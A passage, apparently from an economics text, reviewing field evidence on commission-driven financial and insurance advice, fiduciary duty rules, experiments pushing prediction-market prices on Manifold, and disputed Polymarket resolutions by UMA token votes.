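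Detecting the lie would be harder. Overstating by 0.10 gains a subject 20 cents through the decision and costs him 10 cents in expected pay, and many subjects would not bother to work this out for a net 10 cents. In the flood example, each expert nets 150 dollars by exaggerating. To make the laboratory lie worth that much, the experimenter would have to multiply both the stake and the payments by 1,500, and could owe each subject up to 15,000 dollars for a single forecast. She could produce larger lies for less money by raising the stake without changing k. But the theorem depends on people telling small lies for small profits, which are the hardest to observe when the stakes are a few dollars.

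## Field evidence on paid advice and manipulated markets

Field studies show how advisers and traders behave when their stakes are large. Because researchers can't see what an adviser believes, they look for cases where the right advice is clear, or they change something at random and compare the results.

### Financial advisers and disguised clients

In an *audit study*, researchers train people to pose as clients. They decide what each client needs and wants, so they can judge the advice against it. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent clients with different investments to American financial advisers. Some clients chased returns by moving their money into whatever had recently done well, which brings advisers business. Others held a lot of their employer's shares or low-fee index funds, which track the market. Advisers earn little from either.

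The advisers didn't correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even when a client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. A client who moves $100,000 from a fund that charges 0.1% a year to one that charges 1.1% pays an extra $1,000 a year. A wish to please can't explain this advice, because an adviser who only wanted to agree with the client would have left the index funds alone.

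### Insurance agents in India

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) studies a market in which one product is clearly better for most customers. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. In India, a term policy plus a savings account can be worth over six times as much as a whole life policy, according to a 2013 draft by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar. The work took place in Chennai in 2010 and 2011, according to *Bad Advice*, an entry in the research centre J-PAL's register of field trials.

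In 60 pilot visits, auditors described needs that term insurance would meet, and agents gave the right advice 9% of the time. In the later experiments, agents recommended clearly inferior products in 60–90% of visits, depending on what the auditor told them.

One Indian bank capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for whole life policies and 25% for term policies. The difference in premiums affects commissions more than the difference in rates. A typical savings policy with 10,000 dollars of cover cost about 500 dollars a year, so a 35% commission would be 175 dollars. If term insurance for the same amount cost 50 dollars, a 25% commission would be 12.50 dollars. In the 2016 version of their paper, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar add that agents seemed to care more about how much customers paid than about how much cover they needed.

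Agents also told customers what they wanted to hear. The researchers randomly varied which policy suited the auditor and which one the auditor claimed to prefer. Agents' recommendations depended as much on the auditor's mistaken preference as on the auditor's need, even when the suitable policy would have paid a higher commission. The agent's stake differs from the one in the flood example. He earns nothing if the customer leaves, so he has a reason to agree with her as well as to sell her something expensive.

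The 2013 draft also tested two remedies, one of which was competition. Auditors who mentioned that they had already spoken to another agent got better advice. Competition doesn't change the commission, but it makes bad advice more costly to the agent, because a customer who has heard a second opinion may buy from someone else.

The other remedy was disclosure. From 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to reveal their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. Agents then recommended those policies much less often, but they avoided disclosure by switching to whole life policies, whose commissions were higher and still secret. In the laboratory, by contrast, advisers who had to disclose a conflict exaggerated more.

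The published article's abstract mentions neither remedy, and the disclosure result comes from comparing visits before and after a single date. Both findings therefore deserve less weight than the evidence that the advice was bad.

A ban on commissions reduces an adviser's stake in the decision. In August 2009, India stopped mutual funds from charging the entry fees that paid for brokers' commissions. Britain and Australia also announced bans on commissions for independent advisers. The agents' response to disclosure suggests that a ban should also cover close substitutes, or sellers will switch to products that still pay commissions. A ban may also do harm that the audits couldn't measure. About 90% of Indian life insurance customers bought through an agent, and some of them might have bought no cover if nobody had been paid to persuade them.

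### What a legal duty changes

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied its effects on American sales of variable annuities in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*. A variable annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and later pays her an income, and its value depends on the underlying investments. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities. Egan and his co-authors estimate that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

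An adviser who owned a quarter of the decision maker's project would behave roughly this way. A broker who earned an extra $1,000 from the worse annuity would sell it unless it cost the client more than $4,000. The true share may be smaller, because some of the sensitivity to investors' interests probably comes from clients who notice high fees and refuse to pay them.

In 2016, the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, and annuity sales became more sensitive to expenses. The rule didn't ban commissions, so it worked mainly by giving brokers more to lose from bad advice. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018.

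Sales over time also depend on whatever else changes in the market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, instead compare American states that differ in whether brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In their analysis, the duty could affect advice by raising a firm's fixed costs, such as training and paperwork, or by raising the cost of giving bad advice.

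Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi find evidence that the duty changes both which firms give advice and what bad advice costs them. For example, if the duty costs every firm 100,000 dollars a year, whatever it recommends, some firms will close, and advice will improve only if those firms gave worse advice than the ones that stay. If instead each bad recommendation carries an expected legal cost of 500 dollars, a broker who would have earned an extra 400 dollars from it has a reason to change his advice, and no firm has to close. In the paper's simulations, advice keeps improving as the duty becomes stricter.

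However, a client might sue over an annuity that wasted a tenth of her savings, but she is unlikely to sue over one that cost 0.1% a year more than the best alternative. A fiduciary duty should therefore do most to prevent large distortions and little to prevent small ones. Scoring rules also deter small distortions only weakly.

### Pushing a market price

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tried to manipulate prices in 817 prediction markets and observed the effects. The markets were on Manifold, a website where people bet on topics such as politics, wars, sport and AI. Users traded in a play currency called mana, which they could buy at 100 mana to the dollar, and they could turn their winnings into charitable donations at the same rate.

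Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points in one group and to lower it by five in another, and left the third alone. The right price in any single market was unknown, but random assignment meant the groups should have had similar prices on average without the bets, so any lasting gap between them was an effect of the bets.

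The gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, with a standard error of about 1.4 on the last figure. A five-point push therefore still shifted the price by an average of nearly three points two months later.

Busier markets recovered faster. The table gives the gap after one week, dividing the markets at the median except in the last row.

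| Characteristic | Gap in markets with more of it | Gap in markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Total trading | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 (yes) | 7.7 (no) |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one for total trading is the weakest. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these characteristics at random, so something else about busy markets may explain the faster recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, only 37% of the push disappeared within a week.

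Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance may see a price of 55%, conclude that other people know something, and so have no reason to push the price back down. The result for Metaculus fits this explanation, because a trader who can look up another forecast has less need to rely on the price.

The reward for correcting a price was also tiny. The experiment excluded any market where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, or two dollars. Under the pricing rule Manifold used, a manipulator who spends 200 mana to raise a price from 50% to 55% expects to lose about ten mana, or ten cents, if 50% was right. The next trader can expect to win the same amount by pushing the price back. (This calculation is not Rasooly and Rozzi's.) The amount grows roughly with the square of the price change, as the expected loss from a lie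 does under the quadratic scoring rule, so a small distortion is cheap to create and other traders have little to gain by removing it.

Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved each price by four points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The gap between the prices they had raised and those they had lowered shrank over the six days for which they had complete data, but stayed positive every day. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, although the sample was too small to be sure. The reward for correcting a typical four-point push was still low, at about 60 cents in expectation.

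If the flood city set its spending by a market price, at 1 million dollars per percentage point, a five-point push would add 5 million dollars at first. If the push faded as it did on Manifold, it would still add about 2.8 million dollars after two months. A construction company that earned 5% of the spending would gain 140,000 dollars from that, so it could afford to bet far more than two dollars. But a market that controlled so much money would also attract more traders with a reason to study floods, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts.

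Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, but did not test, that a push of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because traders would need more money to undo it and might mistake an expensive bet for a sign of inside knowledge. They also believe their results understate the danger, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. However, a much larger push might look suspicious and fade sooner.

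### Why earlier tests found less

Earlier field tests had been more reassuring. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, part of the Iowa Electronic Markets that academics ran for research, and reported no lasting effect on prices.

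A presidential election also has polls and many informed followers, so traders have less reason to learn from the price than they do on an obscure question. But 15 bets are too few to rule out a slow recovery. If Rhode and Strumpf had bet in 15 separate markets, and prices there had varied over two months as much as prices on Manifold did, the standard error of the gap between markets where they raised the price and markets where they lowered it would have been about eight points. That is more than the 5.6-point gap Rasooly and Rozzi found.

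Rhode and Strumpf also studied real attempts to manipulate American election markets in the early 20th century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look more popular. These cases show that people try to move prices, but not that they succeed, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without the bets. The same problem arose in 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a prediction market. Trump won, but one result doesn't show whether the right probability beforehand was 50% or 65%.

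### Voters who may have bet on the answer

A manipulator can influence how a market settles instead of moving its price. When users dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of UMA tokens decide it by a Schelling vote, which penalizes those who vote with the minority. The voters can also hold bets on the question they are judging.

In March 2025, one such vote settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. The market's trading volume was about 7 million dollars. The vote settled it as yes, although the two countries didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket told its users that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed. Some users accused one large holder of casting about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts.

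A larger dispute followed that summer, in a market with over 200 million dollars in trading on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. Several news organisations described what he wore to a NATO summit in June as a suit, but the market settled as "no". Traders again accused large token holders of voting for their own bets.

Such accusations are hard to prove. Anyone can see which blockchain address voted and which address placed a bet, but one person can use several addresses. The suit question was also ambiguous enough that a voter with no stake could have answered either way, so the votes alone are weak evidence of motive.

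The penalty can be too weak to deter a false vote. Suppose a voter has tokens worth 5 million dollars and loses 0.1% of them, or 5,000 dollars, if he votes with the minority. He also has a bet that pays 100,000 dollars if the false answer wins. Even if the truth would otherwise be certain to win, he gains on average by voting for the false answer as long as his vote gives it at least a 5% chance of winning. If the false answer wins, the honest voters pay the penalty instead of him.

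In August 2025, UMA's token holders decided that only approved addresses could propose results for Polymarket's questions. This may prevent careless proposals, but token holders still vote on disputed ones, and a voter can still have a stake in the result.

### Measuring bias without seeing beliefs

An audit can show that an adviser gave bad advice, but not that he knew it was bad. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found in 2021 that many Canadian financial advisers make the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients', trading too often and buying expensive funds. Such an adviser may believe his own advice. Removing his commission wouldn't correct his beliefs, though it might remove one reason he holds them.

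Auditors also need a standard for good advice, and people disagree about what it should be. An audit for the European Commission, with 1,200 visits across 27 countries, rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and his co-authors object that the audit counted any recommendation to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, even though under standard theory most people should own some shares.

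Clients' investment results are not a good measure of the advice they received, because results also depend on luck, on what the client wanted and on whether she followed the advice. Audits avoid this problem by controlling what the adviser is told. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, used audits in Hong Kong to compare the advice given to men and women, who in an ordinary sample might have had different savings and aims.

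No field study appears to have used Wüthrich and colleagues' adaptive-payment mechanism. A field test wouldn't need to observe anyone's beliefs if the organisation paying the advisers varied the size of the payments at random.

A city could pay half of its advisers by the quadratic rule and the other half by the same rule with k doubled. The two groups should hold the same beliefs on average, and in theory doubling k halves the exaggeration. If the first group's reports averaged 0.46 and the second group's averaged 0.43, the difference of 0.03 would be half of the first group's exaggeration. The city could then estimate that exaggeration at 0.06 and the average belief at 0.40.

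If individual reports had a standard deviation of 0.2, the city would need about 700 advisers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. It could use fewer if each adviser answered many questions. Higher pay might lead the second half to study the question harder, which would bias the estimate if further study tended to move beliefs in one direction.
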